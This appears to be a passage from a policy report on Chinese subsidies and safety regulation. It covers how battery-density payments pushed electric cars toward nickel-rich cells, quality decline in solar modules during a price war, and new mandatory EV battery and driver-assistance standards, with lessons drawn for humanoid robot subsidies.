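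| Year | Minimum density (Wh/kg) | Payment multiplier by density (Wh/kg) | Base payment for a 300 km car (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None | None | 55,000 |
| 2017 | 90 | 1.0 up to 120; 1.1 above | 44,000 |
| 2018 | 105 | 0.6 from 105; 1.0 from 120; 1.1 from 140; 1.2 from 160 | 45,000 |
| 2019 | 125 | 0.8 from 125; 0.9 from 140; 1.0 from 160 | 18,000 |
| 2020 | 125 | Same as 2019 | 16,200 |

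The agencies had considered a stricter density requirement. Under the original plan, Tesla would have had to raise its pack density 32% by 2020, from about 167 Wh/kg, according to *New year present for OEMs*, an analysis by the commodities consultancy CRU. That implies a requirement of about 220 Wh/kg, which the government then relaxed. Analysts at the broker Huajin Securities interpreted the unchanged top band in 2019 as a sign of official concern about safety.

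The subsidy rules treated safety as a minimum requirement. The 2017 annex made subsidies conditional on batteries meeting several otherwise voluntary national standards, including GB/T 31485 on the safety of battery cells and modules. But the agencies suspended one of that standard's hardest tests, which drives a nail through the battery to cause an internal short circuit. Nickel-rich cells are generally more likely to fail this test. Passing the remaining tests earned no bonus, so makers had a financial reason to exceed the minimum on energy density but not on safety.

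Inspections also targeted the measures used in the payment formula. From 2018, officials made random checks of values such as battery density and energy consumption in factories and at dealers, according to the Shenzhen Municipal Government's *《深圳市2018年新能源汽车推广应用财政支持政策（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*. The International Energy Agency's *Financial Subsidy Policy for the Promotion and Application of New Energy Vehicles* (2021) summarises a later notice that calls for stronger quality supervision to ensure vehicle safety, but lists this separately from the technical indicators.

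### What one car would have earned

An official 2015 catalogue lists a version of BYD's Qin EV with a range of 300 km and a 48 kWh battery weighing 494 kg, or about 97 Wh/kg. The catalogue does not give the battery type, but all of BYD's best-selling models in China used lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries before 2017, according to *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

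If BYD replaced this battery with a nickel-rich one that stored the same energy at 146 Wh/kg, the new battery would weigh about 329 kg, which is 165 kg less. That density is from a car battery listed in a March 2020 catalogue that China Quality News (2020) reproduced. BYD could also wait for LFP to improve. A Chinese government (2020) catalogue from April 2020 lists a car with an LFP battery at 125.06 Wh/kg, barely above the minimum of 125.

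All figures in the table are for a private buyer and a range of 300 km. They use a neutral multiplier for energy consumption, which the agencies began assessing separately in 2018.

| Year | LFP at 97 Wh/kg | LFP at 125 Wh/kg | Nickel-rich at 146 Wh/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55,000 yuan | 55,000 yuan | 55,000 yuan |
| 2017 | 44,000 yuan | 48,400 yuan | 48,400 yuan |
| 2018 | 0 | 45,000 yuan | 49,500 yuan |
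| 2019 | 0 | 14,400 yuan | 16,200 yuan |
| 2020 | 0 | 12,960 yuan | 14,580 yuan |

Switching from the old LFP battery to a nickel-rich one raised a car's subsidy by 4,400 yuan in 2017 and 49,500 yuan in 2018. Almost all of the 2018 gain came from meeting the minimum energy density rather than from the bonuses. Once an LFP battery reached 125 Wh/kg, the nickel-rich car's subsidy was only 1,800 yuan higher in 2019 and 1,620 yuan higher in 2020.

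The 2018 rules also created a deadline. Cars registered between 12 February and 11 June received 70% of the 2017 subsidy, according to Huanqiu's *补贴收紧/门槛提高 新能源车财政补贴新政发布* (2018). The old LFP car would have received 30,800 yuan on 11 June and nothing the next day, while the subsidy for the nickel-rich car would have risen from 33,880 to 49,500 yuan. Makers of cars with low-density batteries therefore had a strong reason to hurry, while makers of cars with high-density batteries had a reason to wait. Comparing defects in cars registered just before and just after the deadline would test whether the rush reduced quality.

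### Why density favoured nickel

A battery's cathode, its positive electrode, largely determines how much energy it can store per kilogram. Ternary batteries, the usual Chinese term for the nickel-rich type, have cathodes that combine nickel with cobalt and either manganese or aluminium. A cell's energy is its charge multiplied by its voltage. A typical ternary cell runs at about 3.7 volts and an LFP cell at about 3.2, so the ternary cell stores 16% more energy for the same charge. Its cathode also usually holds more charge per kilogram, and adding nickel increases this further. The higher subsidy bands therefore encouraged ternary battery makers to use more nickel. In 2018 the nickel-rich car in the example would have earned another 4,500 yuan if its battery had reached 160 Wh/kg.

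Nickel-rich batteries are also less stable when they overheat. Thermal runaway is a self-sustaining rise in battery temperature that can end in fire or explosion. It can start when a crash, overcharging or a manufacturing defect causes a short circuit. As the cell heats up, a nickel-rich cathode breaks down and releases oxygen, which reacts with the flammable electrolyte and produces more heat. That heat can spread the reaction to neighbouring cells.

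Strong bonds with phosphorus hold the oxygen in an LFP cathode in place, so thermal runaway usually starts at a higher temperature and releases less heat, which gives people more time to get out. But LFP batteries can still burn, and the gas they release can explode in an enclosed space. A nickel-rich battery with good cooling and barriers between its cells may be safer than a badly made LFP one.

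### The switch to nickel and back

CSIS attributes Chinese makers' adoption of ternary batteries in new models to the policy changes of 2017 and 2018. *The Promise of Policy*, an industry presentation (Robinson, 2018), also says the density requirements had shifted China's main cathode material from LFP to nickel-manganese-cobalt. By 2020, LFP had 6% of the global market and the two main nickel-based types had 92%, according to figures in *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025).

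LFP then recovered quickly. Finet (2021), a Hong Kong financial news service, reported that LFP overtook ternary batteries in Chinese production in May 2021 and in capacity installed in vehicles in July. In November it made up 56% of installed capacity, and Finet's growth rates imply about 45% a year earlier. These shares include buses and trucks, which may partly explain why they are much higher than the global figure. SMM's *China LFP Battery Output Surged 263% YoY in 2021* reports that LFP made up 57.1% of Chinese vehicle battery output that year. By 2023 LFP's global share had reached 40%.

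LFP recovered while the payment formula still included the density multiplier, which was part of *2021年新能源汽车推广补贴方案*. By then LFP packs could meet the minimum density and the payments were small. *Attribute-based Subsidies and Market Power* (Barwick, Kwon and Li, 2024) estimates that each kilowatt-hour of battery added 3,620 yuan to the cost of making a car in 2015, and that this fell by 19.7% a year. At that rate a 48 kWh battery cost about 72,000 yuan in 2019, so LFP would have needed to be only about 2.5% cheaper to make up for the 1,800 yuan difference in subsidy.

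Other pressures favoured nickel too. Drivers wanted more range, and the subsidy had rewarded range before it rewarded density. Barwick, Kwon and Li estimate that each additional kilowatt-hour of battery capacity adds about 6 km of range. Raising the density of a 400 kg battery from 115 to 145 Wh/kg adds 12 kWh, or about 72 km, without making the car heavier. The government also had targets for battery density. DieselNet, a website on vehicle emissions rules, gives a 2020 goal of 260 Wh/kg for the battery system. Some makers would probably have adopted nickel-rich batteries without the density rule, but fewer would have done so, or they would have done so later.

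### Evidence from the range subsidy

The best econometric evidence on how carmakers responded concerns the range criteria. Barwick, Kwon and Li studied car registrations from 2015 to 2018 in the 40 Chinese cities with the highest electric car sales. They combined these with vehicle specifications, buyer surveys and government test results, including results for models that never went on sale. They then built a model in which buyers choose among cars and makers set prices, battery capacity and vehicle weight, and used it to simulate what makers would have done under other subsidies.

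Of 279 electric models, counting each year separately, 41% had a range at a subsidy threshold or less than 5 km above it. The thresholds were at least 50 km apart, so an even spread of ranges would have put at most about 10% that close. New clusters appeared at 300 and 400 km in 2018, when the government introduced thresholds at those distances. Carmakers reached the thresholds by fitting larger batteries and often by making the rest of the car lighter.

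The weight reductions could also affect safety, since a lighter car tends to protect its own occupants less in a collision but does less damage to others. Barwick, Kwon and Li included the reduced damage to others in a supplementary calculation. They estimate that replacing the thresholds with a payment that rose steadily with range would have removed the clustering and increased total welfare by 135 million yuan a year. Under the actual rules in 2017, a maker received no extra subsidy for increasing a car's range from 260 to 290 km.

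The model assumes that carmakers accept whatever battery density their suppliers offer, so it does not measure the effect of the density multiplier. It does show that carmakers changed their cars to meet subsidy criteria within a year or two. Sales depended heavily on the payments, as the model suggests that removing the central subsidies would have cut electric car sales by 70.9% in 2017. The LFP car at 125.06 Wh/kg suggests that carmakers also adjusted battery density to meet the criteria, but one car is weak evidence.

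### What fire statistics can show

As with robot injuries, a count of fires means little without a measure of exposure, so comparing battery types requires the number of fires per vehicle per year for each. It also requires a large fleet. Suppose LFP cars have one fire per 10,000 vehicles a year and nickel-rich cars have 1.5. Among 100,000 cars of each type, the expected numbers of fires in a year are 10 and 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among a million of each, they are 100 and 150, which would be fairly convincing evidence that the rates differ.

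Fleet age can also distort the comparison. Suppose battery chemistry has no effect, but every car has a fire rate of 0.5 per 10,000 in its first two years and 2 per 10,000 afterwards. If 80% of LFP cars and 20% of nickel-rich cars are more than two years old, the rate is 1.7 for LFP cars and 0.8 for nickel-rich cars. The nickel-rich cars would seem less than half as dangerous just because they are newer. A fair comparison would also have to allow for battery size, mileage, charging habits and vehicle type, and exclude fires that started outside the battery.

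The quality of the maker may matter as much as the battery chemistry. *Subsidizing Industry Growth in a Market with Lemons* (Wang and Xing, 2025) used customer reviews and complaints to identify nine Chinese makers of consistently poor electric cars. These cars had more battery and motor faults and a higher fire risk. In the paper's model of the market from 2012 to 2018, 57% of such makers entered because of the subsidy. The subsidy attracted them because many buyers cared more about a low price than about quality they could not see.

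Wang and Xing also find that stricter range requirements would have kept out more low-quality makers, because makers of short-range cars also tended to have hidden quality problems. A density requirement may have had the same effect. It could therefore have reduced fires by excluding bad manufacturers while increasing them by encouraging less stable batteries. Suppose low-quality makers have 20% of the market and their cars have three fires per 10,000, while other makers' cars have one. The average is 1.4. If the rule halves the low-quality makers' share but the new chemistry raises every maker's fire rate by 20%, the average becomes 1.44. The national fire rate would barely change, even though low-quality makers had lost market share and each maker's cars had become more likely to catch fire.

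When an electric car catches fire, its maker bears only part of the commercial cost. After a fire, sales of other makers' electric cars in the same city fell by an average of 10% compared with other cities, and the effect lasted at least three months. Makers therefore have a reason to support a minimum safety standard that also applies to careless rivals.

### The battery white list

The industry ministry introduced a "white list" of approved battery makers in 2015. Barwick and colleagues report that from January 2016 to June 2019, only cars with batteries from approved companies qualified for the subsidy, and that all of those companies were Chinese. The technical approval system therefore also shut the leading Japanese and South Korean suppliers out of the subsidised market.

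The share of electric models sold in China with Chinese batteries rose from under 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the list of approved battery suppliers cost other major producing regions a combined $5.88 billion, and that Chinese buyers paid more for their cars. Approved suppliers' costs fell as they gained experience, with each doubling of a supplier's cumulative production cutting its unit cost by 7.5%, or by 9.2% in a revised version of Barwick and colleagues' paper. China ended the policy after foreign firms and governments criticised it, although no country filed a formal WTO case.

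Combined with the density rule, the list may have made batteries less safe. CSIS says Chinese battery makers had been slow to develop ternary batteries, partly because foreign competitors such as Panasonic and Samsung had higher technical standards. So from 2017 China was rewarding the chemistry in which the excluded companies had more experience. Inexperience matters because tiny impurities can ruin a cell. Even Tesla and Panasonic at first scrapped 80% to 90% of the output of their Nevada factory. It is unclear whether Chinese ternary batteries of the time had more dangerous defects than imported ones would have.

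### What this predicts for robot subsidies

Robot programmes are likely to create different distortions depending on whether they pay for units, uses or skill. If a government counts robots, a small, cheap humanoid counts as much as one that can work in a factory, so makers would favour small models. These release less energy when they fall but are more likely to end up among the public. If the government counts uses, as in the June 2026 notice, regions and state firms are likely to choose easy ones and stop near the minimum.

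Paying for skill most resembles the density rule, because makers can improve the measured result at the expense of safety. A robot that must complete the same path in 15 seconds instead of 20 has to move a third faster on average, which increases its moving parts' kinetic energy by about 78%. Its maker could also meet the target by making the robot less likely to stop when someone approaches. Beijing's awards for first use could create similar pressure if the required tests leave out safety.

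Governments could reduce this pressure by paying more for shorter stopping distances or lower contact forces. Judging by the range subsidy, these payments should rise gradually with performance, since makers would otherwise stop improving just past each threshold. Governments could also require robots to meet China's recommended humanoid standards to qualify for any subsidy, as they did with battery standards in 2017. Subsidised makers would then have to meet the standards even before a mandatory one was introduced, provided officials did not suspend the hardest tests.

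## Solar panels: how a price war affected quality

Solar panels are a test of the prediction that falling prices first affect the qualities buyers cannot check. Chinese panel prices fell by about two-thirds between late 2022 and the end of 2024, and laboratories found that more panels broke or came apart under stress. The price war probably contributed, but engineers had begun to see glass breaking without an obvious cause by about 2021, before prices collapsed.

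### From new factories to losses

Chinese local governments competed for solar factories by offering cheap land, loans and tax breaks, while high prices in 2021 and 2022 attracted private investors. *中国光伏产业政策、市场趋势及发展对策建议* (Xie, Mou and Wang, 2025), a study from SASAC's research centre, attributes low-price competition to the resulting overcapacity.

The surplus is clearer in factory capacity than in production. Chinese factories made 499 GW of modules (the industry's term for panels) in 2023, 588 GW in 2024 and 620 GW in 2025, according to OPIS's *China Adds Solar Module Quality Oversight to Regulatory Focus* (2026). Worldwide installations were 602 GW in 2024, according to the 2025 market overview from the International Energy Agency's solar programme (IEA PVPS), and about 698 GW in 2025, according to its *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026). S&P Global (China) Ratings (2025), in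 *光伏“反内卷”下的深度调整*, found that makers were generally using only 40% to 70% of their capacity. At those rates, the 2025 output of 620 GW implies a capacity of roughly 890 to 1,550 GW, or 1.3 to 2.2 times what the world installed that year.

Idle factories prolong a price war because manufacturers have already spent much of the cost of building them. If a module costs 0.75 yuan per watt to make, including 0.10 yuan for the factory, a manufacturer selling at 0.70 yuan loses 0.05 yuan per watt. It would lose 0.10 yuan for each watt it didn't make.

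Solar modules in China cost close to 2 yuan per watt in late 2022, about 1 yuan a year later and about 0.7 yuan at the end of 2024. In July 2026 several large makers cut their quoted prices again, and some modules with TOPCon cells, a newer and more efficient design, fell below 0.70 yuan per watt (ETNews, 2026, *中 태양광 모듈 가격 다시 급락*).

Companies in the main supply chain lost 31 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, according to China Securities Journal's *2025年光伏行业攻坚战* (2025). If they made three-quarters of the year's modules in that time, the loss was about 0.07 yuan per watt, or a tenth of the price. The newspaper found that companies cut research first and that the quality of some products declined.

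### Where makers saved money

A module consists of solar cells sealed between two sheets, usually in an aluminium frame. A layer of plastic called the encapsulant holds the cells and sheets together. Makers economised on nearly all of these parts:

- **Glass.** Older modules typically had one sheet 3.2 mm thick at the front. Most modules in new power plants have two sheets, each about 2 mm thick.
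- **Frames.** Makers used thinner frames even as modules grew.
- **Encapsulant.** Some makers used thinner layers and probably pressed the module together faster, which can leave bubbles or let the layers separate.
- **Substituted parts.** Two modules with the same model name can contain completely different materials, as Kiwa PVEL's *2026 PV Module Reliability Scorecard* (2026) explains. Some makers reportedly also used substandard materials or overstated a module's power.

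In PV Tech's *Module quality is suffering as PV producers cut costs* (2025), Tristan Erion-Lorico of the testing laboratory Kiwa PVEL says that some encapsulant changes save only one or two US cents per module. At nine cents per watt, a 600-watt module sells for $54, so two cents is less than 0.04% of the price. A company that makes ten million modules would save at most $200,000 and might have to replace many of them under warranty years later.

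Thinner glass has less protection against small flaws. Makers strengthen glass by heating it and cooling it quickly, which leaves the surfaces compressed and the middle under tension. *Tough Break* (Silverman, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), puts the depth of each compressed layer at about 20% of the glass's thickness, or 0.64 mm in the older glass and 0.40 mm in the newer. A scratch 0.5 mm deep would stay within the compressed layer of the older glass but reach the middle of the newer glass, where the tension can make it spread without any outside load.

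Modules have also grown from about 2 square metres to about 3. Under the same wind pressure, the load on a module rises by about half, and so does the load on each mounting point if the module still has four. *Tough Break* also describes damaged glass edges, sheets pinched together during manufacture, and glass that touches the metal frame. Silverman and colleagues suggest that makers under cost pressure may finish the edges and assemble the modules less carefully.

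### What laboratories and inspectors found

Kiwa PVEL tests modules for buyers and publishes the results in an annual scorecard. The table combines figures from two PV Tech articles, *Record number of manufacturers and failures in Kiwa PVEL’s Module Reliability Scorecard* (2024) and *Record 83% module test failure in Kiwa PVEL’s 2025 Module Reliability Scorecard* (2025), and from Kiwa PVEL's *Exploring the Rise of PV Module Failures and Their Potential Causes* (2026). A bill of materials is a specific combination of glass, cells, encapsulant and other parts.

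| Scorecard | Makers with at least one failure | Bills of materials with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50% | Not given |
| 2023 | Not given | 32% |
| 2024 | 66% | 41% |
| 2025 | 83% | 59% |
| 2026 | 87% | 61% |

The figures for makers overstate the problem because a company that submits more products has more chances to fail. If every bill of materials had a 61% chance of a failure, a maker that submitted two would have an 85% chance of at least one. The rise in the figures for bills of materials is more informative, although Kiwa PVEL has added a test for ultraviolet damage, which creates another way to fail. Makers also choose whether to take part, so the results may not represent the whole market.

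Breakage accounts for about 37% of the failures in the 2026 scorecard, and layer separation for about 34%. In the mechanical stress tests, 26% of bills of materials had at least one broken module, and frames thinner than 35 mm made breakage more common. When the laboratory fired 45 mm ice balls at modules with two 2 mm sheets of glass, 61% broke, compared with 7% of modules with thicker sheets.

When a panel's layers separate, it can be dangerous as well as expensive. Modules for 1,500-volt systems need at least 10.4 mm of insulating distance between their live parts and the edge. In two products from one maker, bubbles reduced that distance to zero after 2,000 hours of heat and humidity.

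Other inspectors have found similar problems. The laboratory RETC gave its top hail rating to 27% of results in 2026, down from 70% a year earlier (PV Tech, *Damp heat and UVID show highest ‘red flag’ rates*, 2026). Intertek CEA inspected more than 340 factories and put over 70% of them in its two lowest grades (Renewable Energy Magazine, *Intertek CEA report reveals common and critical defects in global PV manufacturing*, 2026). These companies sell testing and inspection, so they benefit when buyers worry about quality.

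Chinese official tests do not have that commercial motive, and they also found quality problems. China's national test centre for solar products passed all the modules it tested in 2019 but only 62.9% in 2024, according to OPIS. In 2025 the centre checked 69 batches from 36 companies and found faults in 11 (16%), including low power and failures under mechanical load. If the batches were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 26%. The lower failure rate in 2025 does not necessarily mean that quality improved, because the centre may have selected modules differently.

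Reports from power plants are more alarming but less systematic. PV Tech's *New tests needed to explain high breakage rates* summarises a review that cites evidence of breakage rates of up to 10% in recently built plants with 2 mm glass. In one case, half the modules broke within nine months. Engineers tend to investigate plants with problems, so these figures are not averages.

### Did the price war cause the failures?

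Erion-Lorico thinks makers selling at a loss removed material to limit their losses, though he describes this as speculation. The timing partly supports him, since the share of bills of materials with a failure nearly doubled between the 2023 and 2025 scorecards, while prices were collapsing. Performance improved over the same period in ways buyers can easily measure, such as energy yield, which fits the prediction about hidden quality.

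The price war cannot explain why the glass in solar panels began to break. According to pv magazine's *Solar industry cost cutting sparks record wave of spontaneous glass breakage* (2026), scientists, plant operators and laboratories have seen glass break without an apparent cause since about 2021. By then, manufacturers had already started to use larger modules and thinner glass. Pradeep Kheruka, who chairs the Indian glass maker Borosil, says customers drove the change to thinner glass. He has a reason to blame someone else, but thinner glass does make modules lighter and easier to lift.

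Defect rates by country also fit the price-war explanation poorly. Inspectors from Kiwa PI Berlin, a sister company of Kiwa PVEL, found some of the highest rates in the United States, India and Laos, and only moderate rates in China, according to PV Tech's *Quality inspections reveal US solar modules among those with the highest defect rates* (2025). The United States and India protect their manufacturers from cheap imports, so price pressure there should have been weaker. The inspectors blame the rapid opening of new factories, which strained quality control and staff training. *Navigating the quality challenges of US module procurement* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) also links variable quality in the American market to new suppliers.

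This comparison mostly concerns workmanship, though. A well-run factory can make a weak design perfectly, and an inspector looking for scratches or bad solder might not notice that the frame is too thin. China's moderate defect rate therefore does not rule out designs with little margin for error. Workmanship may have worsened too. According to Solarbe Global, Kiwa PI Berlin found defects in 3.36% of modules before shipment in 2025, the highest rate in more than ten years.

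New cell designs explain some faults but probably not the broken glass. Problems with the metal contacts on cells became more common with TOPCon, and they made up 39% of cell defects in Kiwa PI Berlin's inspections. Cell defects were 22% of the total, so contact problems were about 9% of all defects. Newer cells are also more sensitive to the choice of encapsulant, which makes substituting a cheaper one riskier than before.

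Module size alone does not explain the breakage either, because Silverman and colleagues are also studying plants where 2-square-metre modules broke. They found no single cause and think several factors combine, probably in different ways at different sites. In 2026, researchers at the same laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, measured the surface stress of glass from plants with breakage. Most 2 mm glass met the usual threshold for full tempering, but glass with lower surface stress was more likely to break. *Growing Panes*, a journal article on early failures, focuses on the combination of larger modules and thinner glass.

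Larger modules are partly a way to cut costs, so the two explanations overlap. Competition over cost per watt probably led makers to adopt larger, thinner modules before the price war. Losses then gave them a reason to save on the frame, edge finish and encapsulant, which might have compensated for the change. A better test would use a full list of materials to compare modules of the same design, made in the same factory before and after the price collapse.

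### Why certified modules still broke

Most buyers require modules to pass two sets of IEC tests, IEC 61215 for durability and IEC 61730 for safety. UL (2026), which publishes an American version of the safety tests, warns in the standard's scope that they may not cover every safety aspect of every use.

One weakness is the small number of samples. Suppose 10% of a maker's modules have a flaw that will make them break. If a laboratory tests two, there is an 81% chance that neither has the flaw. It would need to test 29 for a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed module. A maker may also send carefully built samples, or later change suppliers in ways that look minor in the documentation.

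The tests are also short compared with a module's expected life of 30 years. The damp-heat test in IEC 61215 lasts 1,000 hours, while Kiwa PVEL's lasts 2,000. A module whose layers begin to separate after 1,500 hours would pass the first and fail the second.

More fundamentally, glass may break differently in a test than in the field. Silverman and colleagues found that a pristine module under even pressure breaks at a high load and shatters into many pieces. With a large flaw at its edge, the same type of module breaks at almost no load and forms a few long cracks, as modules in the field often do. Testing pristine modules at higher pressure would therefore show little about breakage caused by edge flaws.

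A frame that is strong enough on a fixed rack may fail on a tracker, which turns the module to follow the sun. Farid Samara, an engineer at the assurance company DNV, told pv magazine that module makers and tracker suppliers often want each other to do the structural tests. Solar glass also has no standard of its own, so makers do not report its properties in a comparable way.

### What buyers and investors did

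Large buyers responded by paying for harder tests. More than 400 developers, investors and other companies use results from the laboratory Kiwa PVEL. Each result covers a particular bill of materials, and laboratory staff watch the factory make the samples, so a maker cannot easily substitute better parts. In April 2026 the laboratory revised its programme because of spontaneous breakage, weak frames and hail (Kiwa PVEL, 2026). The new version includes tests that run until a module fails, to show how much margin it has.

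Investors' concern has also had some effect. Henry Hieslmair, another DNV engineer, says investors are worried about spontaneous breakage, and Samara usually demands a much deeper review of projects that use large modules with thin glass. This gives developers who need outside money a reason to choose a stronger module, even if it costs more.

These private checks have important gaps. Kiwa PVEL's subscriber database covers more than 300 bills of materials, but about a third don't name the manufacturer. A household that buys ten panels cannot send an inspector to the factory. Failures also kept rising while these tests were available, although they might have risen faster without the tests.

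### The government's corrections

China had tried to make solar companies compete on performance well before the price war. The National Energy Administration's Top Runner programme, launched in 2015, required developers of selected projects to use modules above a minimum efficiency, initially 17% for monocrystalline modules and 16.5% for multicrystalline ones. The programme probably sped up the adoption of better cells, though their falling cost also helped. But it mainly rewarded efficiency, which buyers could already measure and had a reason to pay for. Like the density rule for car batteries, it gave makers less reason to improve other qualities.

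In 2025 the government urged makers to stop selling below cost and to control output. By the third quarter, losses had narrowed to 6.4 billion yuan, 46.7% less than in the second, and prices had begun to recover. In January 2026 the market regulator told companies to suspend coordinated limits on production, sales and prices because they might amount to a monopoly. By mid-April polysilicon, the raw material for most cells, was 30% cheaper than in early March, and TOPCon modules were 1.7% cheaper.

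The government tried other measures in the spring. *关于调整光伏等产品出口退税政策的公告* (China's finance ministry and tax administration, 2026) ended the value-added tax rebate on solar exports from 1 April. The market regulator called for stricter enforcement of the law against unfair competition, and the industry association proposed a common method for calculating costs. Officials must agree on what a company's costs are before they can prove that it sells below them. By July, module prices were falling again.

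S&P thinks solar is harder to control directly than steel or coal because most solar makers are private. Local governments that want to keep jobs and tax revenue presumably make closures even harder.

Quality rules may work better, since officials can test a panel without knowing what it cost to make. In May 2026 MIIT issued mandatory standards for module safety and for the label that states a module's power. They take effect on 1 June 2027, according to GMT8 Press' *Two mandatory national standards for photovoltaic modules officially released* (2026). The safety standard covers electrical, mechanical and fire hazards. Under the labelling standard, the measured power of a crystalline-silicon module above 250 watts must be within 5 watts of the stated power, according to TaiyangNews' *China Clarifies New Mandatory Solar PV Standards* (2026). For a 600-watt module, that is about 0.8%.

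The rules come late, since China already had 1.29 TW of solar capacity by the end of July 2026, according to Mercom India's *China Rolls Out New Mandatory Solar Module, Energy Efficiency Standards* (2026). The safety standard does not replace an earlier one. In August 2025, China still had no national method for testing and grading the fire resistance of modules, according to the drafting notes for *光伏组件防火性能试验方法* (2025), although Europe and the United States did.

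They may not be very strict either. TaiyangNews reports that a module designed for a pressure of 2,400 pascals must withstand at least 3,600 in a test. This safety factor of 1.5 matches the minimum in IEC 61215. A steady load is also not a good test for spontaneous breakage. MIIT expects compliance to require no large upgrades or costs. The main change is that compliance becomes compulsory.

MIIT closed several loopholes. Old stock has to comply once the standards take effect, and a maker that reworks a module must have it retested and cannot just relabel it. But modules made only for export are exempt if the contract sets the technical requirements, so the Chinese standard will not protect a foreign buyer who does not ask for strong glass.

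The government also has influence as a customer. At a March 2026 meeting in Beijing about the standards, officials and industry representatives called on state-owned power companies to improve their bidding rules, apply the standards early and put safety first, according to SMM's *Symposium on Mandatory National Standards for PV Modules Held in Beijing* (2026). This could help sooner than the standards if the companies stop awarding contracts mainly on price.

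Three other mandatory standards take effect on 1 January 2027 and set limits on energy use and efficiency. In *New national standards for China's PV sector*, Xiao (2026) expects them to phase out modules below 630 watts. The phase-out may close some outdated factories, but efficient modules can still have fragile glass.

### Mostly money rather than lives

Most of these defects cause financial losses rather than deaths. A 100-megawatt plant built with 600-watt modules has about 167,000 of them. If 10% broke, replacements would cost about $900,000 at nine cents per watt, before labour and lost electricity. Some defects are dangerous, since broken glass no longer insulates the live parts properly and a fault on a roof can start a fire. But the laboratories counted failed tests, not injuries, and large solar plants usually have few people in them.

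The owner of a solar plant chooses the panels and bears most of the cost if they are bad, so the owner has a strong reason to pay for tests. With a humanoid robot, the person at risk is often someone other than the buyer. Private testing is therefore likely to protect people near robots less well than it protects solar investors, which makes binding rules more important for robots.

The technical problems with certification apply more directly to humanoid robots. A manufacturer under price pressure could also change a joint, battery or sensor after certification and keep the same model name. Certificates should therefore list the parts and software the laboratory tested, and inspectors should occasionally take a robot from normal production to check that it still matches the certificate.

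## Electric cars: how accidents led to binding rules

China has written binding rules for three dangers of electric cars: battery fires, driver assistance that people rely on too much, and door handles that may not work after a crash. Millions of cars with these dangers were on the road before the rules took effect. Accidents added urgency, but officials had started work on the driver-assistance standard before the crash that made the problem widely known.

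### Battery fires

China's first mandatory safety standards for electric vehicles took effect on 1 January 2021. Exponent (2021), an engineering consultancy, cites the market regulator's figure of about one electric vehicle fire a week in China. The country had about 5 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles at the end of 2020, so that would be roughly one fire a year per 100,000 vehicles. The true rate was probably higher, because the regulator does not learn of every fire.

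The battery standard, GB 38031-2020, allowed a battery to burn eventually. Its main new test covered thermal propagation, in which one cell goes into thermal runaway and heats its neighbours until they do the same. The tester triggered thermal runaway in one cell, and the car had to warn its occupants at least five minutes before the cabin became dangerous. That was enough time to stop and get out of a car that still worked, but it did not help someone trapped after a crash or people living above a garage where a parked car caught fire.

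GB 38031-2025, which MIIT released in April 2025, no longer allows the battery to catch fire after thermal runaway. IGARR's *China* (2025) explains that the battery also must not explode, the car must still give an alarm, and the smoke must not harm the occupants. BEST Magazine reports that the battery has to go two hours without fire or explosion and stay below 60°C. The temperature limit presumably excludes the cell that the tester puts into thermal runaway, because that cell gets far hotter.

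The standard contains seven tests for single cells and 17 for packs or complete battery systems. Two of them are new:

- **Impact from below.** The tester strikes the underside of the battery, as a stone or kerb might. This matters more as makers build the battery into the structure of the car.
- **Short circuit after fast charging.** The battery goes through 300 fast charges, and the tester then short-circuits it. A driver who fast-charges once a week would take almost six years to reach 300, so the test can reveal dangers that a new battery does not have.

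A companion standard for the whole car, GB 18384-2025, requires a physical switch that disconnects the high-voltage system in a single action. According to electrive's *Stricter EV and battery standards take effect in China* (2026), cars had generally relied on a software command, which could fail if a crash damaged the main control system. The switch must work within one second, regardless of the software's state.

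electrive also describes the new standard as meaning that batteries must no longer present any risk of fire. That goes too far, because the thermal propagation test starts with a single cell, while a severe crash can crush many at once. Reports that China made battery safety compulsory for the first time, such as Ngo (2025), in *China mandates ‘No fire, no explosion’ safety rule for EV batteries*, also overlook the mandatory standard of 2020. The real novelty is the ban on fire.

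The ban has applied to newly approved models since 1 July 2026 and will apply to existing ones from 1 July 2027. A maker that got a model approved in June 2026 could therefore sell it for another year with a battery that met only the old standard. This gave makers a reason to hurry, as the subsidy deadline of June 2018 had.

It is too early to judge enforcement by the number of fires, because the first cars approved under the new standard have been on sale for five months at most. Batteries that fail during approval never reach the road, so the quality of the approval process matters a great deal. MIIT itself has criticized that process, saying in October 2026 that some carmakers had rushed out new models without enough validation, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026). The ministry and three other agencies proposed requiring more technical detail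 on testing from January 2027 and rejecting models that are poorly tested or backed by false data.

MIIT's statement is some of the clearest official support for the erosion hypothesis because it says that competition shortened tests in an industry that already had mandatory standards. It does not show how common shortened tests were or whether they caused any particular accident.

### Driver assistance and the Xiaomi crash

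On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three people. Xiaomi said the car's driver-assistance system had been controlling it at 116 km/h when the system warned of an obstacle at a section under repair. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h within a few seconds of the warning. At 116 km/h a car travels 32 metres every second, so even an attentive driver would have had little time to react.

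China calls such systems "combined driver assistance" because they steer and control speed at the same time. The driver remains responsible and must watch the road. Advertising these systems as self-driving can make drivers less attentive, and a software update can change how a car behaves after drivers have got used to it.

MIIT acted on both problems in less than three weeks. At a meeting on 16 April 2025, it told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do, and to test software updates properly and get them approved instead of trying them out on customers. The ministry and the market regulator had tightened their supervision of updates in February, a month before the crash, so the crash seems to have sped up a change that was already under way.

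MIIT also began developing the mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, before the March 2025 crash. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the work began in 2024, after earlier recommended standards for single-lane and multi-lane systems. The standard will take effect on 1 January 2027. The crash may have made the final text stricter, but only a comparison of drafts from before and after it could show that.

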